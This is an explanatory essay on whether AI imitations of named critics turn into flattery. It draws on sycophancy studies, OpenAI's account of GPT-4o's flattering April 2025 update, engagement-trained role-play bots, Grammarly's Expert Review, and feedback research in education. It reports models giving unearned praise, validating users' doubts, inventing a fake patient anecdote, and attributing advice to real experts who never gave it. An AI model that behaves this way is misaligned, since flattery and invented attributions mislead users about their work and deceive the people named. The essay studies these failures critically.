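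Users seem to like flattery. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality than those of a model that didn't flatter them. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more. A novelist who feels the same way would trust the flattering imitation of Pask more than the accurate one.

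The strongest evidence that this preference is weak comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Working at Meta, they examined three collections of human choices and separated deserved agreement from undeserved agreement, which most earlier studies had not done. In all three collections, the chosen reply and its rival were most often equally agreeable. The rest divided like this:

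| Collection | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

When the two replies differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the invented 60%, and 52% of the time in the third. With the same penalty and starting odds as before, a 59% preference would lead to soft reviews about 80% of the time, and a 52% preference about 23% of the time. The comparison is loose because agreeing with a claim isn't the same as praising a chapter, but it suggests that the choice of raters and their instructions could make a large difference.

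People also favoured agreement more when the user's claim was valid than when nobody could verify it. For claims about the user's own actions and work, agreeable replies in HH-RLHF had an advantage of 15 points if the claim was valid and 9 if it was unverifiable. In Community Alignment, the advantage was 3 points for valid claims and slightly negative for unverifiable ones. A model trained on such choices might still learn to agree whether or not the claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these collections, so they can't tell whether it would.

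The researchers trained a small model on another AI's judgments, which developers increasingly use in place of human ratings. The AI judge scored replies according to a written description of some value, such as empathy. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, and trained the model once to embody each value and once to embody its opposite. Undeserved agreement averaged 39.9% for the values and 36.9% for their opposites, with the largest difference for supportiveness. The description of social harmony, which another AI had written, included an instruction to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Values picked at random increased undeserved agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who describes kindness carelessly can therefore train a model to flatter, even if no human rater prefers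 flattery.

Giving 14 models a paragraph about the user just before the question raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot that remembers how many years the novelist has spent on the book might therefore be kinder. But asking for a notoriously severe critic is a fairly clear sign of openness to disagreement, and models agreed undeservedly with users who seemed open to it about 14% of the time, compared with 34% for users who seemed closed to it.

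### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, training on users' approval seems to have made ChatGPT worse. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

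Within days of updating GPT‑4o, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account from OpenAI, describes the change in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

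A hypothetical calculation shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest review 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the thumbs signal counts for 10% of the total, the honest review still scores 0.05 higher overall. If it counts for 30%, the flattering review scores 0.05 higher, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before.

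OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the mistake. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and appeared to like it, but that trial also measured approval, through ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it was likely to miss a model that had learned to seek approval too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

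The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without that signal. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Both accounts concern ChatGPT speaking as itself, and neither reports how the update affected its impersonations of real people.

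### Measuring praise that the work doesn't deserve

Most tests of sycophancy measure agreement, but a review can agree with the novelist about everything without praising the chapter, or disagree and still call it brilliant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise separately. Their method estimates how much praise a reply contains, $P$, and how much the situation warrants, $W$:

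$$W = a\,\sigma\big(b + c\,(V - E)\big), \qquad \text{excess} = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

$V$ is the quality of what the user wrote and $E$ is the quality one would expect from that user, both between 0 and 1. A five-year-old who solves an easy sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves it, because less is expected of the child. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps warranted praise within limits. The researchers fitted the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ to human judgments separately for praise of the person, their effort and the result, then combined the three amounts.

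Given two replies, only one of which human judges had marked as having too much praise, the method scored that one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. When the labels came from two experienced schoolteachers who had no part in designing the method, it did so 84% of the time. The teachers agreed with each other only moderately, so what counts as too much praise is partly a matter of opinion.

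The researchers then tested four models on chemistry, economics and arithmetic questions, moral arguments, and statements that sound profound but mean little. In half the tests the user's contribution stood alone, and in the other half the user added "What do you think?" These are the shares of replies with excessive praise:

| Model | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
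| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

(The paper also gives GPT-5.4 an overall rate of 15.1%, which doesn't match the average of its two figures here.)

Asking for an opinion, as the novelist does, produced more unearned praise for the same work. The subject mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 42% of the moral arguments but only 0.3% of the chemistry answers. The models mostly exaggerated how insightful a contribution was. Claude told one user that a shallow argument was "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". Fiction is probably more like moral argument than chemistry, because there is no answer key for judging it.

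Praise also varied much less than it should have. Between the contributions that deserved the least praise and those that deserved the most, the warranted amount rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's average praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The exact ratio depends on the fitted scale, but the weakest contributions got too much praise and the best got too little. The excess score counts only the first error.

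To apply the method to Pask, a researcher would have to replace $W$ with the amount of praise in Pask's own review of the same chapter. An ordinary assistant may be right to give a novice's first attempt some praise, but if Pask would give none, any praise in her name is excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied who the user was but never asked the model to impersonate anyone. They also didn't compare the same model before and after preference training, so their results show how common excess praise is but not what causes it.

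Newer models may flatter less. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These are the company's own measurements of an assistant, not of named personas. They suggest, though, that reducing flattery in general might make a model's impression of Pask more accurate but its impression of a generous critic less accurate.

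### Training characters to keep people talking

Role-play services have another reason to please their users, because they want people to stay and come back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models on user behavior, such as whether people answered a message or requested a different one. The chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one that scored highest. In tests on the app, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the number of users who kept returning by more than 30%.

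A system like this can soften a character without changing the underlying model. Suppose one in ten of the model's Pask reviews is soft, and soft reviews always score higher. If the service generates four candidates each time, at least one will be soft in 34% of cases, and the novelist will see a soft one. A novelist who uses the button to reject every harsh review would train the reward model to score soft reviews higher.

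But keeping people talking doesn't always require flattery. A novelist who is furious about a harsh review may argue with Pask for an hour, and a system that counts messages would score that as a success. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure flattery, so their results can't show which effect was stronger.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence, covering 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mainly on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. In a separate task, annotators gently challenged a character and marked any reply that broke its description. Meta also tried predicting which replies would get a thumbs-up, but found that people often gave one at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. A model trained directly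 on these predictions could learn to flatter, so Meta used them only to help choose training examples.

The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second version and the eighth, and from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions on a broader set of conversations. Training for engagement therefore doesn't have to make characters less faithful, at least if someone also checks fidelity. But the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the same 15 versions. The model also refused and lectured people less over time, and Nie and colleagues don't break down the tone figures by character, so it isn't clear whether the grumpy characters became more cheerful or the change in tone came only from fewer refusals and lectures.

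Meta's annotators could also check each reply against a written description of the character. Raters of a Pask review usually have no such description, only Pask's name in the prompt.

### Whether a named critic softens too

The evidence that preference training can encourage flattery comes mostly from assistants speaking for themselves. Applying it to a named critic is an inference, and the effect there could be weaker or stronger. It could be weaker because a reward model scores a reply together with the request, so it might learn that people who ask for a severe critic prefer severity. Some personas also reduce flattery by themselves. It could be stronger because Jun and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo much worse at playing immoral characters, although Pask is not an immoral character.

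Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that flattery gains most when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, because that person often shares the mistaken belief. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings would be a particularly bad guide to whether the AI is portraying Pask faithfully, because the person giving them wrote the chapter.

Researchers could test whether training on approval softens an AI's imitation of named critics. They would need an open model whose developer has released versions from before and after preference training. They could give both versions the same old reviews by a severe critic and a generous one, then ask each version to rate, as each critic, manuscripts that both critics had already judged. If the training softens the imitation, the later version should be more lenient than the earlier one when imitating either critic.

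## Observations of products that speak as named experts

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case of software giving advice in real experts' names is Grammarly's Expert Review, which Newton objected to. Grammarly, best known for its proofreading program, launched the feature in August 2025 and renamed itself Superhuman two months later. Subscribers, who paid $144 a year, got suggestions on their drafts under the names of Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson, the late Carl Sagan and hundreds of less famous people. Superhuman withdrew the feature in March 2026, so the evidence about it comes from a few people who tried it before then and described what they saw.

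### How Expert Review worked

When a customer opened a draft and clicked a button, the program displayed a series of experts with suggestions under their names. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, in the interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the names came from widely used language models. Newton had assumed that the company drew up the list itself. Mehrotra compared the process to giving a chatbot a piece of writing and asking it who would give the most useful feedback, then having it base its feedback on those people's most interesting works.

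Customers couldn't ask for a particular person. Newton found that they could only click on topic tags the program generated and see who came up next. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026) quotes Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer at The Atlantic whose name other people had seen in the tool. Tiffany tried to get the tool to show its version of her by pasting in many of her articles and fake ones written by a chatbot, but never succeeded. A novelist who wanted Pask's opinion would have got it only if a model happened to pick Pask for that chapter.

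Each expert's name appeared with a check mark beside it, similar to the badge on verified social media accounts. A short explanation below the suggestion identified which of the expert's works had "inspired" it and linked to a source. *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that the links were often broken or led to unrelated articles. Some led to archived copies of Verge stories that contained no advice about editing.

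The company's disclaimer denied any affiliation with the experts or endorsement by them. It appeared in the tool's side panel and a few hundred words down a support page. Mehrotra said this made the arrangement very clear. Newton thought the design was misleading because Swisher's name appeared in blue next to the advice, with nothing beside her name to show that a program had written the advice. A customer who read the panel carefully would have known that Swisher wasn't involved, but not whether the advice resembled hers.

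### Exposure and withdrawal

The feature attracted little notice for seven months. On 4 March 2026 Wired reported that it was giving advice in the names of dead professors, and two days later The Verge reported that it was using the names of The Verge's own staff. Superhuman first responded by letting experts opt out by email. Defector's *Vindicated At Last In My Years-Long Loathing Of Grammarly* pointed out that there was no list of the experts and no way to search for a name, so living writers first had to find out whether the tool used theirs, and dead writers could not opt out at all.

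On 11 March the company disabled the feature, and Angwin filed her lawsuit later that day. Mehrotra apologised and acknowledged the experts' complaint that the tool had "misrepresented their voices". He told Patel that it was "not a good feature" for experts or users, that a product manager and a couple of engineers had probably built it, and that very few people had used it.

He also agreed with Patel that nobody can work out how a person edits from their published work, so a good imitation needs the expert to demonstrate it. This helps explain the Carreyrou suggestion, because *Bad Blood* shows how Carreyrou writes but contains no advice to other writers about their drafts.

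The objection is weaker against an imitation of Pask, because her published work consists of judgments on other people's writing. But she reviews books that an editor has already chosen and improved, so her reviews may be weak evidence of how she would treat a first draft.

### What the testers saw

Newton's test allows a rough comparison with a human editor, because he had also edited the draft he gave the tool, a colleague's report on a protest at OpenAI. He wanted a tighter opening and less exposition, and wondered whether the story could address the wider backlash against AI. The two suggestions he describes from the tool would both have made the piece longer. "Carreyrou" suggested sensory imagery at the start, and "Swisher" suggested a narrative digression that Newton thought of doubtful value. Unlike Newton's edit, both suggestions embellished the piece without questioning what it was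 about, though two suggestions are a tiny sample and neither was an imitation of Newton.

In two other reports, both from people who knew how the named expert really edits, the imitation got the substance of the advice wrong as well as the tone. Under Patel's name, the tool advised adding emotional words to a headline to raise the stakes. Patel replied that he had never said anything like it in more than 15 years as an editor. The other report is about Sean Hollister, a senior editor at The Verge who has edited Bonifield's work. PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) quotes Bonifield's finding that "Hollister" recommended adding a parenthesis with context the article already gave, whereas the real Hollister prefers to avoid repetition.

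The most damaging suggestion appeared under the name of Angwin, an investigative reporter. According to *Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, the tool suggested replacing the factual first sentence of an investigative article with an anecdote about a patient called Laura, whose medical privacy had been violated. Laura didn't exist, but the tool had written the anecdote in full and offered a button to paste it in. Angwin pointed out that publishing an invented anecdote like this could end her career.

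The same essay describes a test by the author Benjamin Dreyer, who gave the tool lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin-looking text that designers use to fill a page. The tool responded with writing tips from "Stephen King". Any human reviewer would have said there was nothing to review. The tool could evidently produce advice without judging the text at all, so it is hard to learn from that advice how severe an expert would be.

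Kieran Barker, the least aggrieved of these observers, reviewed Grammarly's new features for Carleton College more than four months before the scandal. In *Grammarly Revisited*, Barker (2025) describes giving the tool an old philosophy paper about one of Plato's dialogues. It suggested illustrating Socrates's argument with a modern example and credited the idea to the philosopher John Dewey. Barker thought this was reasonable advice but not an expert's, and found the suggestions "usually quite basic". They were relevant to a paper's subject but not tailored to what its writer was trying to do.

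### Whether the tool flattered its users

The testers agree that the advice was generic, and Barker's review makes it unlikely that anger alone explains their opinion. But there were only a handful of testers, and several had just discovered their own or their colleagues' names in the product. Journalists writing about a scandal also have good reason to quote the worst examples. Nobody published a random sample of the suggestions, so we don't know how often the tool gave useful advice, or advice that suited the expert.

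Generic advice is also different from flattery, and none of these testers complained that the tool had praised bad work. It offered edits that customers approved or discarded one at a time, and it gave no overall verdict that could be too kind.

That format can still mislead. Suppose the novelist had run the opening chapter through Expert Review and Pask's name had come up. The tool might have suggested describing the smell of the mother's wardrobe on page one and shortening one of the brother's lines. Pask would tell the novelist to throw away those pages, but a program that only improves paragraphs can't give that advice. After accepting a dozen small changes, the novelist might reasonably conclude that Pask had no larger objection.

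To prevent this misunderstanding, the company would have to ask the model for a verdict on the whole piece first, and offer edits only if the expert would think the piece worth editing. Changing the model's training wouldn't fix it, because a model with no tendency to flatter would cause the same misunderstanding in that product.

The design probably explains much of the blandness too. A model chose the experts because they fitted the topic, and nobody had asked for a severe one. The advice then had to apply to whatever the customer had pasted in and connect, at least loosely, with a published work. Wired, as quoted by PC Gamer, found the tool citing four sources of inspiration for one suggestion: the style guide author William Strunk, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, the novelist Margaret Mitchell and the writing scholar Virginia Tufte. The suggestion, to replace repetition with "vivid,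 varied sentence patterns", was too general to reveal much about any of them.

Grammarly could have tested whether the names made any difference by removing them from a hundred suggestions and asking writers who had worked with the experts to match each suggestion to its supposed source. If the writers did no better than chance, the names were only labels. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) quotes the philosopher John Kaag, who suspected this was the case and thought the company was using scholars' names to make the feedback seem more credible.

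Another Grammarly tool, the AI Grader, did give verdicts: it predicted the mark a customer's own instructor would award. Barker found that it tended to look up the instructor's speciality and deduct marks from essays that didn't mention it. A paper on Shakespeare could lose marks with a specialist in Russian literature for leaving out Tolstoy. Such deductions are unflattering, but they represent the instructor no more faithfully than flattery would.

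An ordinary chatbot lacks two of Expert Review's restrictions, so the user can name any critic and ask for an overall opinion. In TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature*, Lance Ulanoff describes trying this after the scandal. He gave Gemini a news story from his own site and asked what Lance Ulanoff would say about it as an editor, then asked the same about Patel and King. Gemini produced a detailed analysis for each. Ulanoff was well placed to say whether the analysis in his own name was right, but he discusses only how readily the chatbot complied.

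### Clones that the expert helps to make

Mehrotra hopes to bring experts back with their consent. Under his plan, they would build their own agents on Superhuman's platform, as he says some already have, and keep 70% of the revenue. Unlike Swisher, an expert who builds an agent can decide how blunt it should be.

On 18 March, a week after Expert Review closed, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, emailed Wes Fenlon, a senior editor at PC Gamer whose name had appeared in the tool. It offered him a single payment of $2,000 for a clone of him, made with his consent, that would review writing about games. Fenlon would define a few principles of editing and then check that sample outputs sounded right. He found the offer insulting, but conceded that GPTZero's method at least started from how editors work. Superhuman bought GPTZero three months later (Nichols,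 2026, *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*).

GPTZero's method gives the expert control over delivery and criteria, but perhaps not over verdicts. The clone of Greg Altman, a television producer who had already signed up, criticises comedy sketches by considering whether the situation is grounded, whether the "unusual thing" in it is clear and escalates, and whether the dialogue makes it funnier. These criteria direct the model to the right parts of a sketch, but they don't specify how well a sketch must do on each before Altman would call it good.

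To find out whether the clone is too lenient, Altman would have to compare its ratings with his own, on bad sketches as well as good ones. Checking that the samples sound like him wouldn't reveal this, since the clone could write a lenient review in his style.

The expert may also have a reason to leave the clone too kind. An expert who gets 70% of a subscription earns more if customers stay, and a customer whose work gets one star every week may cancel. But severity might be exactly what people would pay Pask for. Neither company has published figures showing which effect is stronger.

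Kaag's own clone was built more cautiously. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, whose chatbot quotes his commentary word for word to readers. It can therefore give his actual opinion of *Walden*, but not his opinion of a reader's own essay on the book, because he never recorded one. Pask could make a similar clone about the novels she has reviewed, but it couldn't give her opinion of an unpublished chapter.

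### Doubles of executives and advisers

Delphi, the best-known of the companies that make business doubles, builds a voice and text chatbot from its owner's content and instructions, so the owner can tell it to be blunt. Lennybot, the double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, runs on Delphi's software and has about 100 conversations a day, according to The Straits Times. It disagreed with a reporter about who would buy her peanut brittle, which shows that a double built with consent doesn't have to agree with every user.

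That call is weak evidence that Lennybot is severe, though. Lennybot corrected one assumption in the plan, and the reporter doesn't say that it gave any opinion on whether the company was worth starting. She also didn't put the same pitch to the real Rachitsky. He likes his double enough to send people to it, but he became an adviser to Delphi in 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

The people who use these doubles are often those least able to check them. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, recommends hers to people who can't afford her fee. Greg Buzek, whose retail research firm normally sells to companies, charges individuals $30 a month to talk to his. Someone who can't get an hour with Cohn can't compare her with her double, and so is less likely to notice if the double is gentler than she is.

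Jeremy Allaire's double at Circle is in a better position, because its users also deal with Allaire himself. He built it with Claude as a drafting aid, and opened it to his staff because he was impressed by how well it captured his thinking. Staff can try an idea on the double before taking it to him, so the same idea may get a response from each.

This could work as a continuous test, but it would catch only verdicts that are too kind. Employees will bring Allaire proposals that he rejects, and he will hear that the double had approved them. If the double is too harsh, employees will drop good proposals and he will never learn of them. To catch that error as well, he would need to review a random sample of the ideas the double had discouraged. So far, the only published assessment of the double is his own impression of it.

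### Newton's double and the real Newton

The most informative comparison with a real person involves Newton again. Some months after the Grammarly affair, a colleague he edits at the newsletter Platformer built an agent to imitate him and described the results there in *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* The agent used Claude Fable 5, then widely considered the most capable public model. It had nearly six years of Platformer posts, a record of every edit Newton had made to the colleague's articles, and almost a year of the team's private chat.

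The colleague, not Newton, chose the agent's instructions. Newton evidently knew about the project, since he accepted the agent's first pitch for a column and the newsletter published the account.

Correcting the agent was fairly easy. Its first column, about layoffs at Microsoft, spent too long on the wording of the company's statement. The colleague had Claude compare the column with real ones from Platformer. Claude concluded that Newton usually asks who made a decision and who bears the consequences, and it revised its own guidelines to match. The columns improved after this and some instructions to be more concrete, but they still contained about one factual error for every two columns.

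The novelist could use this method by asking the model to review a little-known book that Pask has reviewed, then giving it Pask's review and asking what its own review got wrong.

The agent had learned Newton's priorities as an editor. It asked for stronger openings and for clear and charitable use of quotations and sources. But the colleague estimated that about 70% of its comments were off the mark, compared with about 5% of Newton's. This directly tests Mehrotra's claim that an imitation needs to see how the expert edits. The agent had Newton's real edits to the colleague's articles, yet it mostly failed to apply his standards to a new draft.

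The colleague still thought the useful 30% was worth having because the agent was so fast. At those rates, ten comments from Newton would include about 9.5 useful ones. The agent would have to make about 32 comments to match that, and about 22 of them would be off the mark. Someone who has worked with Newton for years can quickly discard those 22, but the novelist has never worked with Pask and would have to wonder whether each of the 32 was useful.

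These percentages are one person's rough impressions. The colleague knew which comments came from the agent, and the usual irritations of using a chatbot may have influenced the estimate. The percentages also measure whether a comment was helpful, which differs slightly from whether Newton would have made it, since a faithful imitation would also reproduce the unhelpful 5% of his comments.

The account contains little about severity and only one small sign of softening. The agent objected to the word "dunk", meaning a public put-down, which the colleague had used for an angry post by the investor David Sacks in a roundup of social media posts. The colleague attributed the objection to prudishness. The agent also had a noticeably different temperament from Newton's in the team's chat, even though it had hundreds of his messages to learn from. Neither observation shows that the agent judged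 articles more kindly than he does.

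## Evidence from tutoring on harsh and gentle feedback

An accurate imitation of Pask could still leave the novelist worse off if its verdict led them to abandon a book that one more draft would have saved. A flattering imitation could do as much damage by removing the reason to write that draft. The closest evidence on both risks comes from education, where researchers have spent decades testing how criticism and praise affect people's next attempt.

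### When feedback lowers performance

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 comparisons between people who got information about their performance and people who got none, with 23,663 observations in total. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But in over a third of the comparisons, the people with feedback did worse.

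Some of those reversals are probably chance, because the average comparison rests on only about 39 observations. But Kluger and DeNisi concluded that neither chance nor the difference between good and bad news could explain the pattern. *Feedback Interventions* (1998), their shorter account, reports no evidence that news of failure and news of success differ, on average, in their effect on performance. So these results don't support the claim that bad news generally makes people do worse, which would favor the flattering reply, or the claim that it generally makes them do better, which would favor the harsh one.

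Their tentative explanation is that people compare feedback with a goal and work to close the gap, but can attend to only a few gaps at a time. Feedback can direct their attention to the task or to themselves, and people who are thinking about themselves have less effort to spare for the work. Consistent with this, feedback helped less when it contained praise or destructive criticism, both of which are likely to make people think about themselves.

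By this account, the tactful reply is weaker in one way, because it opens by complimenting the novelist ("You know this family well"), while every sentence of the harsh reply is about the chapter. A model could instead praise the chapter by saying that the details of the house are exact. But ridicule can make writers think about themselves even when it doesn't mention them, and many would hear "two people read their diaries aloud" as a remark about their talent.

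The studies behind these figures covered subjects far removed from fiction. Schools Week, an education newspaper, reports that only 19 of the 131 took place in schools, and most of those were about classroom behaviour rather than learning. Others were about workers' use of ear protection and hockey players' body checks.

Kluger and DeNisi also found that feedback helped less when the task was complex or unfamiliar, as writing a first novel is, so that "people who probably need feedback the most benefit the least". They advise setting goals before giving feedback, because feedback about an existing goal is likely to keep attention on the work. The novelist could do this by telling the model what the chapter is meant to achieve before asking for Pask's opinion.

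A discouraged writer may also never attempt another draft, and theorists disagree about how likely that is. According to *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation* (Fong, 2014), the most prominent view is that negative feedback generally harms motivation, but rival views allow for no effect or even a benefit.

### The same criticism with a different note

*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested whether adding one sentence to criticism changes what pupils do with it. Pupils aged 12 and 13 at an American school wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers, all white, commented on the drafts as usual, with suggestions, some encouragement and about eight corrections of spelling, punctuation and grammar per essay.

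The researchers then attached one of two notes that the teacher had handwritten in advance. One explained the comments by saying "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers didn't know which pupil got which note, and the pupils didn't know they were in an experiment.

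Each year 44 pupils took part, half Black and half white. In the first year they could choose whether to revise the essay. In the second year the teachers required a revision and marked it out of 15.

| Outcome | Pupils | Neutral note | High-expectations note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised the essay (year 1) | Black | 27% | 64% |
| Revised the essay (year 1) | White | 64% | 82% |
| Average mark for the revision (year 2) | Black | 9.33 | 11.50 |
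| Average mark for the revision (year 2) | White | 11.55 | 12.13 |

The percentages come from very few children. Among Black pupils, 3 of 11 revised after the neutral note and 7 of 11 after the other note. Yeager and colleagues also report a larger gap, 17% against 71%, after adjusting for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft. In the second year, that other note raised Black pupils' marks by 0.97 standard deviations. White pupils' marks rose by 0.49, which could have been chance. But the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant in either year, so the experiments are better evidence that the note helped than that it helped Black pupils more.

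Yeager and colleagues attribute the effect to trust. A pupil who reads a page of criticism can't tell whether the teacher has high standards or a low opinion of the pupil, perhaps because of the pupil's race, and the note removes that doubt. Consistent with this, the gain in marks came from Black pupils who had previously said they distrusted the school. Their estimated mark rose from 6.9 to 10.9, while that of Black pupils with high trust stayed at about 12.

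Earlier laboratory experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) suggest that ordinary praise doesn't have the same effect. University students wrote a draft letter, and the researchers attached each student's photograph to it so that the students would expect the critic to know their race. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, some got criticism alone, some got criticism with general praise, and some also got an assurance that they could meet the high standards required. Yeager and colleagues report that general praise did not improve Black students' response to the criticism, whereas feedback that included the high standards and the assurance made them less suspicious of bias and more motivated. White students responded much the same to all three. In follow-up experiments, neither high standards alone nor an assurance alone was enough.

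A model that softens Pask's verdict by adding compliments therefore uses the method that failed in the laboratory. The novelist already knows from Pask's reputation that her standards are high, but her reputation gives no assurance that the novelist can meet them.

However, the effect may not be robust. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) was the first attempt to repeat Yeager and colleagues' experiment in a new setting. It randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to a high-expectations message or a control message and did not reproduce the result. The students already trusted their institution and instructors, so there may have been little mistrust to remove. The original effect may also have been partly luck, because statistically significant results from groups as small as 11 tend to be exaggerated.

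*Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes a course that teaches teachers to write such notes. Its main pilot compared 36 volunteers' confidence and understanding before and after the course, with no control group, so it can't show whether their pupils learned more.

Kalkstein and colleagues developed the course partly because human teachers also soften or withhold criticism. Teachers do this to spare pupils' feelings or protect their own image, especially with pupils from marginalised groups. Yeager and colleagues warn that such pupils may take inflated praise as a sign that the teacher expects little of them. If a chatbot infers that the novelist is a beginner and has Pask soften the criticism, the novelist could likewise conclude that Pask expects little of them.

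### Who can give the assurance

"I know that you can reach them" is a claim about the pupil, and the teachers had some basis for it because they had taught these pupils for most of a school year. The researchers left out pupils with D and F averages, who might have found the note insincere, and A pupils, who might have seen little to improve. A novelist whose chapter fails outright may have more in common with the excluded D and F pupils than with the pupils the experiment helped.

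Pask has never read anything by the novelist. A model that has her say "I know you can do this" invents a belief for her, and the novelist, knowing her reputation, may not believe it. The model could instead give Pask's verdict and then add an assurance in its own voice, tied to something on the page: "Pask would tell you to bin this. Speaking for myself, the details of the house are exact, and a new version can use them." That is honest as long as the details are exact, and it doesn't promise that the next draft will succeed, which the model can't predict.

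### Praise from an AI tutor

Students may respond differently to encouragement from an AI than from a teacher. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 students on introductory programming courses two text-based tutoring sessions of about half an hour each. The students had to explain in plain English what short pieces of code did. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person played both.

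The students rated both tutors highly. The median score for connection with the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the supposed human and 16 for the supposed AI, and the median scores for enjoyment were 11 and 10 out of 12. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The students felt equally competent after both sessions.

In the interviews, eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care, and some found its greetings and jokes artificial. Others said compliments such as "nice thinking" kept them going. Vu and colleagues cite an older study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students discounted a computer's praise because they assumed it praised everybody.

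Praise in Pask's name might escape that discount, because Pask is known for not praising everybody.

Criticism may also be easier to take from a machine. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the supposed human, and one said that an AI "wouldn't judge" their mistakes. Some of them saw the pressure as a reason to try harder. A user who asks for Pask by name may want some of that pressure back, and a chatbot that softens her criticism would remove it.

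When a session ran late, the tutor offered to give the student the answer. Three students took this as an insult, a sign that the tutor lacked confidence in them, and one said it "made me feel like I wasn't close at all". The tutor had meant to be considerate, as a model might when it impersonates Pask and suggests a smaller, easier project.

Vu and colleagues didn't check whether the students believed what they had been told about the tutors, and several students remarked that the "human" tutor sounded like an AI. They also didn't measure learning, and they warn that the results might differ in subjects such as literature, where feedback is more subjective.

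### Whether satisfied learners learn more

A learner can be pleased with feedback that is wrong. In one of Vu and colleagues' sessions, a student wrote that a piece of code removed everything except text from a list, when it removed the text. The tutor, playing the AI, accepted the answer. The student discovered the mistake only when the tutor showed some model answers, and blamed the tutor's error on the AI's poor memory, although the tutor was a person. The novelist has no model answer to check a review against, so an AI tutor's record in programming or science may be a poor guide to the quality of its reviews of fiction.

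Researchers have also made the mistake of trusting satisfaction. Kluger and DeNisi criticise an influential 1956 review for treating people's frequent liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. Vu and colleagues report that more recent work has found only limited and inconsistent links between what students think of feedback and what they do with it or learn from it.

The feedback students rate as more useful sometimes also helps them more. In a programming course, students who didn't know the source of their feedback rated their instructor's as more useful than GPT-4's, and those who got the instructor's feedback improved their work more. But a 2026 meta-analysis cited by Vu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between AI and human feedback in either learning or students' opinions, and results varied widely between studies.

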